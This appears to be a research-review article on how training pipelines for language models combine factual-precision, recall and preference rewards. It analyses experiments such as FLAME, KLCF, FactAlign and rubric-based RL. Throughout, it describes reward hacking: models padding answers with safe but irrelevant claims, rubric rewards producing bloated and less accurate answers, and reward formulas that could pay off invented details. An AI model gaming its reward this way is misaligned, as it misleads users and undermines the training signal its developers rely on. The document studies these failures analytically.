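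The reference lists are also short, averaging 11 facts per biography and 7 per LongFact question. A recall of 10.9% on biographies means that Gemini covered little more than one listed fact per person. The extraction instructions may explain the low recall, because they direct the model to list facts that offer "new insights or something unusual" and to avoid general statements. A sensible short biography would miss many such facts. Rating the facts afterwards can't add back an ordinary but essential fact that the model didn't extract.

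The comparison between the two models is more informative because both were scored against the same lists. On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38, yet their recall differed by less than two points. Gemini's additional claims added very little coverage, and its precision was ten points lower.

Jafari and colleagues used the importance scores to measure recall for the top one or five facts as well as for the whole list. Models covered the most important facts more reliably than the rest, which suggests that the low recall scores overstate how often a reader would miss something essential.

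### Deleting the key fact

A more direct test is to remove an important fact from an answer and see whether the score falls. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 6,733 questions. GPT-4o wrote a one-paragraph answer to each question, then produced one version without the most important piece of information and another with that information falsified.

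The VITAL metrics revive TREC's labels, with GPT-4o as the assessor. To measure recall, GPT-4o lists facts from source documents and marks each one "vital" or "okay". VITAL recall is the share of vital facts that the answer contains. To measure precision, GPT-4o labels the answer's own claims by importance, whether or not they are true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that are supported.

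| Questions | Metric | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| | VITAL precision | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| | Recall, all facts | 24.4% | 18.6% | 23.2% |
| | VITAL recall | 40.9% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| Single-answer | FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| | VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| | Recall, all facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
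| | VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Removing the key fact leaves FActScore and VITAL precision practically unchanged, as one would expect of precision measures. Both recall measures fall.

For single-answer questions, the importance labels help. VITAL recall drops by nearly half when the key fact is missing, while recall over all facts drops by less than a third. VITAL precision is also much more sensitive to a false key fact than FActScore is.

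The labels add little for open-ended questions, where VITAL recall falls by 27% of its original value and ordinary recall by 24%. The edits also removed much more than one fact, shrinking the open-ended answers from 29 claims to 20 on average. Any measure of coverage should fall when an answer loses nearly a third of its claims, so the experiment doesn't show that VITAL recall would detect a single important omission in a biography.

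Wanner and colleagues also tried a stricter test that flags an answer if it lacks any vital fact. On open-ended questions, it flagged 87% of the original answers and 91% of those with the key fact removed, so it barely distinguishes the two. The lists for these questions have about ten vital facts each, and almost no paragraph includes them all. Even on single-answer questions, the test flagged 54% of the original answers. Either GPT-4o often left out something essential when it answered, or it labeled too many facts vital when it wrote the lists.

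All the answers came from GPT-4o, so the study doesn't rank models. VeriFact and *Beyond Precision* do compare models, but newer models have since overtaken all the ones they tested. The scores from both are better evidence about the metrics than about what current models can cover.

### Who decides which facts matter?

Disagreement among assessors has been measurable since the TREC evaluations. In the pilot, two people independently drew up lists for the same questions. The average scores differed, but the eight systems ranked the same under both sets of lists, except that two nearly tied systems swapped places.

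In a larger check, Lin and Demner-Fushman asked nine more people to label the existing TREC facts as vital or okay, then recomputed every system's score with each person's labels. They compared the resulting rankings with the official ones using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the year. Researchers generally aim for 0.9, so the overall rankings were fairly stable.

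Scores on individual questions were less stable. In the 2005 evaluation, the median system scored zero on between 35 and 58 of the 75 questions, depending on who supplied the labels. The labelers worked from a fixed list of facts, so these figures don't reflect any disagreement about which facts should be on it.

To fix this, they combined the assessors' opinions by giving each fact a weight equal to the number of assessors who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. Rankings based on all ten sets of labels agreed better with the individual assessors, with an average τ of 0.93 to 0.94. Some of this improvement was automatic, because each assessor's labels were among the ten. Only adding a second assessor made a significant difference, although adding more kept reducing the number of zero scores. In *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*,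 Dang and Lin found that the method also made the TREC 2006 evaluation more stable with little extra effort.

Stable rankings are less reassuring for training than for evaluation. A ranking averages over dozens of questions, so one odd label hardly matters, but in training each answer gets its own reward. The effects of random odd labels should partly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but the model will learn any consistent preference in the labels.

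The newer metrics face this risk because they replace a panel of people with one or a few language models. In the VITAL experiment, GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose which fact to remove, compiled the lists, assigned the labels and did the scoring. The metric could therefore agree with the edits just because the same model made both decisions. A second opinion from GPT-4o would not be as valuable as one from a second person.

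A fact's importance depends on who is asking. A student and a biographer would want different facts about Marie Curie. Wanner and colleagues concede that it isn't established whether someone's occupation, accomplishments or birthplace matters most in a biography. They leave the choice of weights open, but suggest that it would have to follow users' preferences and might vary with the topic. Nobody has yet tested whether users would agree with the weights a model assigns.

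## How do training pipelines combine accuracy with preference?

Measuring recall requires someone to list the facts a response should include. Many training pipelines skip this list and use a preference signal as a rough proxy for what factual precision doesn't measure, such as relevance and completeness. Developers then have to combine the precision and preference signals, which often disagree.

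Training pipelines have combined accuracy and preference signals in three ways. Some use a weighted sum to add the signals into a single reward. Others use routing, which applies the accuracy signal only to requests that call for facts. Others restrict the training data, for example by discarding pairs in which the more accurate answer is much shorter or much less helpful. Several pipelines mix these methods.

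### Separate rewards, added together

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual single preference score with three rewards. They trained T5-large, a small model from Google, to answer ambiguous questions from supplied passages. Crowdworkers marked its answers for irrelevant or repetitive text, incorrect or unverifiable facts, and missing information. They then trained a separate reward model to detect each kind of fault.

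The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each clause (the text between commas or semicolons), with a weight of 0.3. The factuality model does the same for each sentence, with a weight of 0.5. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, with a weight of 0.3.

The first two terms add up over the answer, so this is a form of point-counting, and the weights determine how much reward filler earns. If the reward models judge correctly, a true but irrelevant sentence earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if it has one clause and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 if it has two.

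To see what each reward contributed, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time. The reward models themselves supplied the scores below.

| Rewards in training | Relevant clauses | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
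| No factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made up more facts. Without the completeness reward, it was concise and mostly accurate but left out relevant information.

Changing a weight had a similar but milder effect. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, the average length rose from 75 to 110 and the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of relevant clauses fell from 64% to 43%. Longer answers were more accurate because the model could copy from the passages. A model that writes from memory can't do that, so the result doesn't apply to biographies.

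People also compared 200 of the fine-grained model's answers with those of a model trained on ordinary preferences from the same crowdworkers. They judged the fine-grained model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred its overall quality in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the other model's in 24.5% (49 answers), with ties in the rest. That difference could easily be chance. Still, the separate rewards did no visible harm to preference, even though the other model was trained on preference directly.

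This may be partly because overall preference is hard to predict. The reward model trained on whole-answer choices matched people's choices on 57.2% of pairs, while the completeness model reached 70.9% on its narrower task.

### Routing by type of request

A factuality reward is of little use when a user requests a poem or a bedtime story. *FLAME*, a 2024 method from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon and Meta, therefore first uses a language model to check whether a request needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. Of the 3,200 requests in its starting set, 1,013 did.

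The sorting affects both stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate good answers. People wrote the answers to ordinary requests, but the model itself wrote the answers to fact-based ones, before any such training.

That choice came from a pilot study on biographies with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Giving the model search results raised its factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. But when the researchers trained it to imitate those biographies without the search results, its precision was only 35.7%, compared with 37.9% when it imitated its own unaided biographies. Precision fell further, to 23.5%, when they used DPO with search-assisted biographies as the preferred answers and unaided ones as the rejected answers. The researchers suggest that the model learnt to state things it did not know.

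The second stage is DPO on two sets of preference pairs. The model itself rates how well answers to all kinds of requests follow the instructions, on a scale of 1 to 5, which yields about 18,500 pairs. For the fact-based requests, a verifier also ranks answers by factual precision, which yields another 3,300 to 4,200 pairs. Training draws equally from both sets.

The table shows results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The win rates are on the 805 AlpacaEval requests, against the model trained on preference pairs alone, which scores 50% by definition. The other columns are for biographies.

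| Training | Win rate | Precision | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| + preference pairs | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| + factuality pairs | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| + both sets | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Full method (both stages changed) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Preference training added 3.5 correct facts per biography and 8.2 incorrect ones. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced both. The full method produced the most correct facts of the five methods, with 6.5 fewer errors than preference training alone. Its judged win rate against preference training alone was 51.2%, which is no measurable difference, since the margin of error with 805 requests is about 3.5 points.

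The researchers say that factuality training by itself degrades the ability to follow instructions, but their figures show only that factuality pairs helped less than preference pairs did. Factuality pairs still raised the win rate from 27.1% to 40.8%.

When the researchers dropped the routing and built factuality pairs from every request, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8% and correct facts from 23.7 to 21.7, while precision rose by about two points. Routing therefore seems to preserve detail and preference but slightly reduce precision. The researchers also tried choosing the factuality pairs by a weighted sum, adding five times the precision to the 1-to-5 rating. This gave a win rate of 50.1% and precision of 45.1%, too close to the results from separate rankings (51.7% and 44.9%) to say which arrangement is better.

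Routing also depends on a classifier that makes mistakes. *FLAME* tried classifying individual sentences so that the verifier could skip phrases like "Of course", and precision fell to 42.9%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had a language model pick out fact-seeking questions from real conversations, but it picked so many poor ones that they generated artificial questions instead.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, measured how much such mistakes reduce accuracy. Their system adds verification scores to a preference reward model, and a router decides which checks each request needs. One check verifies facts, and another runs code to test requirements such as a word limit. The version built on a small Llama model picked the better of two chat answers 66.4% of the time, compared with 79.5% when the researchers chose the right check by hand. With GPT-4o mini the difference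 was much smaller, 73.1% against 76.7%.

### Constraints on the training pairs

*FLAME* also discards a factuality pair if the two answers' instruction-following ratings differ by more than 0.5. This prevents DPO from training on pairs in which the accurate answer is far less helpful, but it also removes pairs in which the accurate answer is far more helpful, which would have been the best ones to learn from.

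Chen and colleagues instead used only pairs whose answers were within 10% of each other in length. The model did not lose detail, but the judge preferred its answers to the base model's only 37.8% of the time.

The win rate was still 51.0% after the imitation stage, so almost all of the fall happened during DPO. The table shows the results of both stages for each test set. Leading models reached only about 40% precision on Factory-Hard's questions when it came out. FactBench-Hard and AlpacaFact contain real or realistic user requests, and FAVA contains mixed information-seeking questions.

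| Test | Supported claims after imitation | Supported claims after DPO | Growth | Win rate after imitation | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 26.2 | 32.4 | 24% | 55.7% | 47.2% |
| Biographies | 8.9 | 12.1 | 36% | 56.5% | 48.3% |
| FAVA | 18.5 | 26.6 | 44% | 49.0% | 33.7% |
| AlpacaFact | 22.9 | 33.9 | 48% | 43.1% | 32.5% |
| FactBench-Hard | 21.3 | 33.0 | 55% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
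| Factory-Hard | 7.1 | 16.4 | 131% | 54.9% | 30.1% |

The win rate tended to fall most where the number of supported claims grew most. On Factory-Hard, supported claims more than doubled and the win rate dropped by 25 points. An 8-billion-parameter model training on its own answers is unlikely to have learnt twice as many specific facts about obscure subjects. It more likely added general statements that a search engine can easily confirm. This is an inference from six averages. Chen and colleagues don't check the DPO answers for such statements, but they did find them when they trained with GRPO.

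Length matching can't prevent this, because it doesn't control an answer's content. A helpfulness filter like *FLAME*'s would target the problem more directly.

Any such threshold limits the length difference within a pair, but it doesn't ensure that the preferred answer is longer about as often as it is shorter. If the preferred answer is 8% shorter in most pairs, those pairs all pass a 10% limit and the model can still learn to write less.

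### A reward with three terms

For online training, Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, put accuracy, detail and preference into one formula:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

The first term is smoothed precision. The second rewards the number of supported claims, S. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's answer and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are constant weights. A response scores −1 if it breaks the required format, which puts the reasoning before the answer.

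The judge in training is the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One prompt instructs it to answer the question itself, then compare its answer with the new one. It must ignore length and should not try to verify facts. For the final evaluation, the researchers switched to GPT-4o, a much stronger judge, so that the trained model could not score well just by matching the smaller judge's preferences.

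W exists to penalize answers like the one about Leon Wildes, which consisted mostly of correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on the first two terms and would score poorly only in a comparison with an answer about Wildes himself.

The researchers trained five versions of the model, each with different weights. The table gives averages over the six test sets.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
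|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

According to the paper's introduction, a model rewarded only for factuality learns to give much shorter, less detailed answers. In the precision-only ablation, however, GRPO raised supported claims from the imitation-stage model's 17.5 to 30.0. Relevance suffered, with a win rate of 43.5%.

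The smoothed form explains part of this, because it gives one-claim answers a low reward. But five correct claims score 0.83, while forty claims at 70% precision score 0.68, so a model could still increase its reward by writing shorter answers.

The starting point probably mattered more. The prompt used to generate the imitation data asked for as many specific details as possible, and the KL penalty discouraged the model from moving far from that style. Since the model's answers were already detailed, the easy way to raise precision was to drop doubtful claims and add safe ones. Chen and colleagues give no figures for the runs in which answers became shorter, so it isn't clear how those runs differed.

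With the detail bonus added and λ at 0.01, precision and detail both rose further, but the win rate fell to 36.9%, the lowest of all. The researchers examined the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

The bonus had an oddly large effect for its size. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more supported claim adds about 0.0003 through the detail term. If that claim is certain to pass, it adds about 0.0064 through the precision term, twenty times as much. The incentive to pad came almost entirely from the precision term and existed even without the bonus.

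The model trained with the detail bonus also had higher precision than the model trained only for precision. This couldn't happen if training had found the most precise answers available. Either the bonus helped the model discover padding sooner or the runs differ by chance. The paper reports one result per setting, so differences of a few points in this table may not be repeatable.

With the preference term added at μ = 0.1 and no detail bonus, the win rate recovered to 54.4%, but precision dropped by 1.6 points and supported claims by one compared with rewarding precision alone. The paper presents this version as its main model, so its headline figures come from a reward with no detail term.

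The new answers were clearly preferred on two of the six question sets in the average, with win rates of 65.2% on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies. Preference was roughly even on the other four, where win rates were between 47% and 53%.

The preference term made answers relevant again without adding detail. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a similar bonus for beating the base model's answer also left the number of claims almost unchanged.

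With all three terms in the reward, a λ of 0.01 produced about four more supported claims but lowered precision by one point and the win rate slightly. At 0.1, the model made 44.2 supported claims, 88% more than the base model, but lost to it more often than it won. Chen and colleagues consider a λ of 0 or 0.01 reasonable, depending on whether users want only direct answers or some related information as well.

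### Choosing λ and μ

The weights act as exchange rates. For λ, the rate follows from the marginal rule. Suppose a long answer has a smoothed precision of F, and the model could add a claim with probability p of passing. The precision term changes by about (p − F)/T on average. The detail term rises by about λp/S, and S is roughly F × T. Adding the two, the claim raises the expected reward when

p > F² ÷ (F + λ)

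If F is 0.70, the threshold is 0.70 without a detail bonus, 0.69 with λ at 0.01 and 0.61 with λ at 0.1. The smaller λ hardly changes which claims are worth making, but with the larger one, noticeably more doubtful claims are worth making too. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of claims, which is an advantage of the logarithm. With a bonus of λ × S, each new claim would add the same amount to the reward however long the answer was, while its effect on precision shrank, so past some length adding almost any claim would raise the reward.

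The formula doesn't measure whether the added claims are useful. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 added 11.4 supported claims and 4.2 unsupported ones, so 73% of the added claims were supported, which is higher than the average for the answer. This was an improvement on the formula's first two terms, but the win rate fell by six points.

With μ at 0.1, a win adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision. That is too little to prevent severe cases of the Wildes problem. Suppose an off-topic answer has 40 supported claims out of 41, and an answer about Wildes himself has 14 out of 20. With λ at 0.01, the off-topic answer scores 0.99 and the relevant one 0.79, including its bonus for winning. The relevant answer would score higher only if μ were above about 0.3.

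Chen and colleagues tested μ only at 0 and 0.1, so nobody knows how 0.3 would work in practice. That value might make a λ of 0.1 safe, giving detailed answers that stay on topic. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this reward. They found that the relevance term contributed little and that the reward rose with the number of filler claims.

Average rewards are a poor guide to these weights, however. Going by the test results, the model trained on precision alone would score about 0.741 on precision plus 0.1 times its win rate, slightly more than the 0.735 of the model trained on exactly that sum. Yet the preference term clearly had an effect. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a term's influence depends on how much it varies within a group. If two of four answers win, the preference term gives them 0.1 more than the other two, which can outweigh a modest difference in precision.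 The detail term at λ = 0.01 separates an answer with 25 supported claims from one with 35 by only 0.003.

The version of GRPO that Chen and colleagues used only subtracts the group average, which leaves the size of these differences unchanged. The original version also divides by the group's spread, which complicates the choice of weights. *GDPO* (2026) shows that different combinations of rewards can then produce the same training signal. For example, two answers with totals of 0 and 1 end up with the same scores as two with totals of 0 and 2. *GDPO* therefore normalises each reward separately before adding them. *CorrGRPO* (2026) warns that the components with the largest spread can dominate the normalisation, and corrects for this using the correlations between rewards. Its experiments covered code generation, tool use and agent security, so they did not test the problem or the correction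 on factuality.

Some researchers have stopped simply adding the rewards together. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, argues that adding a hallucination penalty to a task reward invites reward hacking in long answers. Its training method weights claims by importance, so that padding doesn't dilute a serious error, and gates the penalty with thresholds based on the distribution of task rewards. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines precision with coverage of a checklist through a harmonic mean. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as two scores of 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.18 instead of 0.5, so a high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on the other.

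### When the judge overlooks errors

Chen and colleagues told their judge not to check facts. There is a good case for this, because the verifier already checks accuracy, and a small model checking facts from memory would reject true claims it had not learned. However, false details can make an answer look more helpful.

In the paper's own example, the models were asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The base model gave precise founding details and annual visitor numbers, many of them invented, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out doubtful figures and said only that the emergency department was one of the busiest in the city. It also gave the address twice and remarked that, like many healthcare facilities, Bellevue had played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic. A judge that ignores truth could reasonably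 find the base model's answer more informative, in which case W is 0 for the trained model's answer.

In that situation, the sum lets a higher chance of winning offset an error. If an answer has 28 supported claims out of 40, one added falsehood lowers the precision term by 0.016. With μ at 0.1, adding it increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of winning by more than 16 percentage points. If false details turned a certain loss into a certain win, the model could add seven of them and still earn a higher reward. With μ at 0.3, a single falsehood would need to raise the chance of winning by only about five points. A larger μ would therefore keep answers about Leon Wildes on topic but also increase the reward for invented details that help an answer win.

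This may not have happened at μ = 0.1, since unsupported claims rose only from 10.1 to 10.8 when the researchers added the preference term. But the evaluation can't rule out subtler effects. GPT-4o did not look up claims either, and the researchers did not have people check the answers because they considered it too expensive.

Judges can overlook errors even without instructions to do so. Peng and colleagues tested six preference reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones. On its normal setting, the models chose the correct answer 73% to 83% of the time. On the hard setting, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, they did so only 20% to 35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. If such a model supplied the preference term, the combined reward would regularly favor elaborate wrong answers over plainer correct ones unless the accuracy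 term were large enough to offset the preference.

Peng and colleagues combine a preference model with a fact checker, which compares two answers and checks only the claims on which they differ. This greatly reduces the searching needed. The system adds the fact checker's score to the preference score, with every weight set to 1. On the hard pairs, accuracy rose from 34.6% with the preference model alone to 60.2% when GPT-4o mini did the checks. By default, the checker used the underlying model's stored knowledge. Giving it a search engine made the results slightly worse, possibly because the retrieved pages contained irrelevant material.

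They then used both scoring systems to choose DPO pairs for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from its own answers. Pairs chosen by preference alone lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 54.8% to 51.6%. With pairs chosen by the combined score, this time with small open models doing the checks, accuracy was 55.3%. On MT-Bench, where a judge rates conversations out of 10, the two trained models scored 6.0 and 6.1, so adding the checks didn't visibly lower preference scores. The study didn't count claims in long answers, so it doesn't show whether the combined score also preserves detail.

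## Can coverage of the needed facts be rewarded directly?

A preference judge rewards coverage only indirectly, when it happens to favour the more complete answer. Developers can instead include recall in the reward, but they must then choose what to measure it against. A target number of claims is the simplest choice, but it ignores which facts the answer contains. A list of needed facts is more specific, but it may include facts the model hasn't learned and omit others that would be useful.

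### A target number of claims

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) avoided making a list of needed facts by using F1@K, which gives an answer full recall once it has K supported claims. They set K at 100 and labelled an answer good if its F1@100 was above 0.75 and bad otherwise. About half the answers passed. They then trained with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which is related to DPO but learns from individually labelled answers instead of pairs.

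This label strongly favours long answers. Even an answer with no errors needs more than 60 claims to pass, while an answer long enough to have full recall passes at any precision above 60%. To offset this, Huang and Chen also labelled each sentence, calling it good only if the evidence supported every claim in it. Sentence labels also show the model which part of an answer was wrong.

Training ran for three rounds, with new answers sampled from the latest model before each round. The table shows the results on LongFact questions with an added request for as many details as possible.

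| Model | Precision, before | Precision, after | Claims, before | Claims, after | F1@100, before | F1@100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 77.4% | 79.6% | 66.8 | 135.1 | 61.7 | 86.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 74.4% | 78.3% | 81.5 | 106.7 | 66.9 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.9% | 78.5% | 121.5 | 132.6 | 80.0 | 87.3 |

Precision rose for all three models, so the extra length did not come at its expense. But Gemma's answers doubled in length, so a reader would also meet nearly twice as many unsupported claims, about 28 instead of 15. Llama 3, which already wrote long answers, added about 17 supported claims and dropped about six unsupported ones. (The formula printed in the paper counts false claims toward recall too, but the published scores match the usual version, which doesn't.)

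Sentence labels account for much of the precision. After one round, Gemma's precision was 78.4% with them and 73.3% without them. Huang and Chen also mixed in general preference data. Training on that data alone raised F1@100 to 68.9 but cut precision to 69.9%, which fits earlier evidence that preference training makes answers longer and adds errors. Leaving the preference data out was even worse, because the model began to repeat itself.

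Developers can use this method to adjust the balance between precision and completeness. Huang and Chen labelled some answers by precision alone and others by recall alone, and changing the mix moved the trained model along a curve from more precise to more complete.

### A list of what the model already knows

A list compiled from an encyclopedia would contain facts that a small model never learnt, and the model could earn credit for those only by guessing. The *FLAME* pilot suggests this risk is real, since a model trained to imitate biographies written with search results wrote less precise biographies itself.

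Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, draw the list from the model's own answers. In their method, KLCF, the base model first writes eight varied answers to each training question. A second model extracts the claims, and a verifier checks them against Wikipedia. The researchers keep the supported claims, then remove duplicates and minor details. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced about 38 true claims per question to a checklist of 11.

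Every item on the checklist is something the model has already stated correctly at least once, so training only has to make the model more likely to state it again. But sampling is an imperfect test of knowledge, because the verifier can't distinguish a lucky guess from a fact the model knows. A guess that is right one time in ten has a 57% chance of being right in at least one of eight answers.

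During training, a small model marks each checklist item as stated, contradicted or missing. The recall reward is the share of all items marked as stated. The precision reward is the same share with the missing items left out. If an answer states six of the 11 items, contradicts one and omits four, its recall is 6/11 = 0.55 and its precision is 6/7 = 0.86.

Neither number covers claims outside the checklist, so an answer could add false ones without lowering either. KLCF therefore adds a truthfulness reward. A copy of the base model, fine-tuned on the verified and refuted claims, estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the reward is the average of these estimates. The fine-tuned model was right 83% of the time on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. It needs no search, so computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056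 for FActScore.

The best-performing mix gave a quarter of the weight to recall, a quarter to checklist precision and half to truthfulness. The reward also included a small preference term and penalties for bad formatting and for answers longer than 850 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall here means progress toward 64 supported claims of any kind, not coverage of the checklist. GPT-4.1 was the judge for the win rate.

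| Reward | LongFact: recall | LongFact: precision | LongFact: win rate | Factory-Hard: recall | Factory-Hard: precision | Factory-Hard: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.4% | 68.5% | – | 23.9% | 30.2% | – |
| FActScore | 63.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% | 25.3% | 31.8% | 35.9% |
| Checklist only | 72.9% | 67.2% | 95.0% | 24.3% | 26.6% | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.8% | 24.3% | 49.2% | 15.3% |
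| Full KLCF | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% | 29.6% | 35.0% | 65.5% |

The full reward, which combined the checklist with truthfulness, improved precision and recall on both tests. Rewarding the checklist alone lowered precision, while rewarding only truthfulness produced precise answers that the judge rated poorly.

The win rates should be interpreted with caution. On Factory-Hard, the judge preferred the checklist-only answers, in which barely a quarter of the claims had support, and rejected the truthfulness-only answers, in which half did. It was told to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, and it evidently gave comprehensiveness far more weight or missed the errors. The base model was also easy to beat on LongFact because it had not been trained to answer questions and wrote much shorter answers. However, the method also worked on the instruction-trained version of the same model,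 raising LongFact recall from 41.2% to 68.6% and precision from 78.8% to 80.8%.

The list's own contribution is less clear. In a second set of runs, which began from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, Li and colleagues compared KLCF with a reward that combined FActScore and a plain count of claims. KLCF had higher LongFact recall (66.8% against 65.2%) and precision (78.3% against 75.7%), and the judge favoured it more often (79.3% against 70.3%). But the recall measure counts any supported claim, so these tests can't show whether KLCF covered more of the facts a reader needed.

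An example from the KLCF paper shows what the method fixes and what it doesn't. When asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the instruction-trained model gave the wrong birthday, Oxford college and American law school. After KLCF training, it got all three right, but it also added several sections, and in one it wrote that she collaborates with international legal bodies.

A checklist drawn from the model can't include a needed fact that the model never produced. Li and colleagues accept this trade-off deliberately, because they want the model to express what it has learnt, not to learn new facts.

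### A list taken from the source

The facts a summary should contain are all in the document it summarises. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. GPT-4o listed the clinical facts in each conversation once, before training. The researchers measured a note's recall against that list and its precision against the conversation.

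Claim-level F1 is well defined here without an arbitrary K, because precision and recall both refer to the same short text and a true statement from outside the conversation doesn't belong in the note. The model can also read the conversation, so it can look up every fact the reward requires.

The reward was F1 multiplied by ten. On held-out conversations, precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. On ACI-Bench, a set of conversations from another source, precision rose from 88.6% to 90.8% and recall from 65.2% to 69.7%. Setting the reward to 0 for any note with an F1 below 0.6 gave almost the same results after two passes through the data instead of three.

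The same GPT-4o-based evaluator that supplied the reward also measured these gains. In a separate check, GPT-5 compared notes the model wrote before and after training. It preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity but rated the two sets about equal for factuality, although the paper's abstract lists factuality among the improvements. Every listed fact carries the same weight, so a note loses as much for omitting a passing remark as for omitting an allergy.

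### When coverage is the whole reward

Most questions don't come with a source text, so developers often use a rubric, a checklist of requirements that people or language models write for one prompt. A typical item requires the answer to list at least three symptoms of a disease. The usual reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies, which is recall with no precision term.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on about 12,500 medical prompts. Three leading models then compared its answers with the base model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

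| Quality | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

With a reward for coverage, answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and contained more false claims, because the reward barely penalizes additions. A reward for precision can have the opposite effect, shrinking answers until they say very little.

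The rubrics may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something and 8.6% for avoiding something. Less than half of that 8.6% concerned factual errors. In training, the share of satisfied "contain" items rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of satisfied "avoid" items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers stress that these are correlations, and they didn't train on a rebalanced rubric to test the explanation.

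Asking the model for facts it didn't know may also have contributed. About half the weight was for specific medical statements, which weren't limited to facts that a 7-billion-parameter model knows. KLCF's checklist is designed to avoid that problem, but precision still slipped when Li and colleagues used the checklist alone, so the lack of a penalty for other false claims probably matters too.

A stronger verifier reduced the drop in overall rating on medical prompts but didn't eliminate it. The rating fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini checked the rubric and by about one point when the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did. GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit when a rubric item asked for two things and the answer supplied only one.

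The judges had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer, so they were not neutral about length. The judge in the KLCF experiments, whose instructions mentioned comprehensiveness instead, favored long answers.

### FORK's precision term

*Eat Your Precision*, from researchers at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon, repeats this experiment and adds the missing term. Its reward, FORK, scores an answer on its coverage of the rubric and on the share of its sentences that are necessary and correct.

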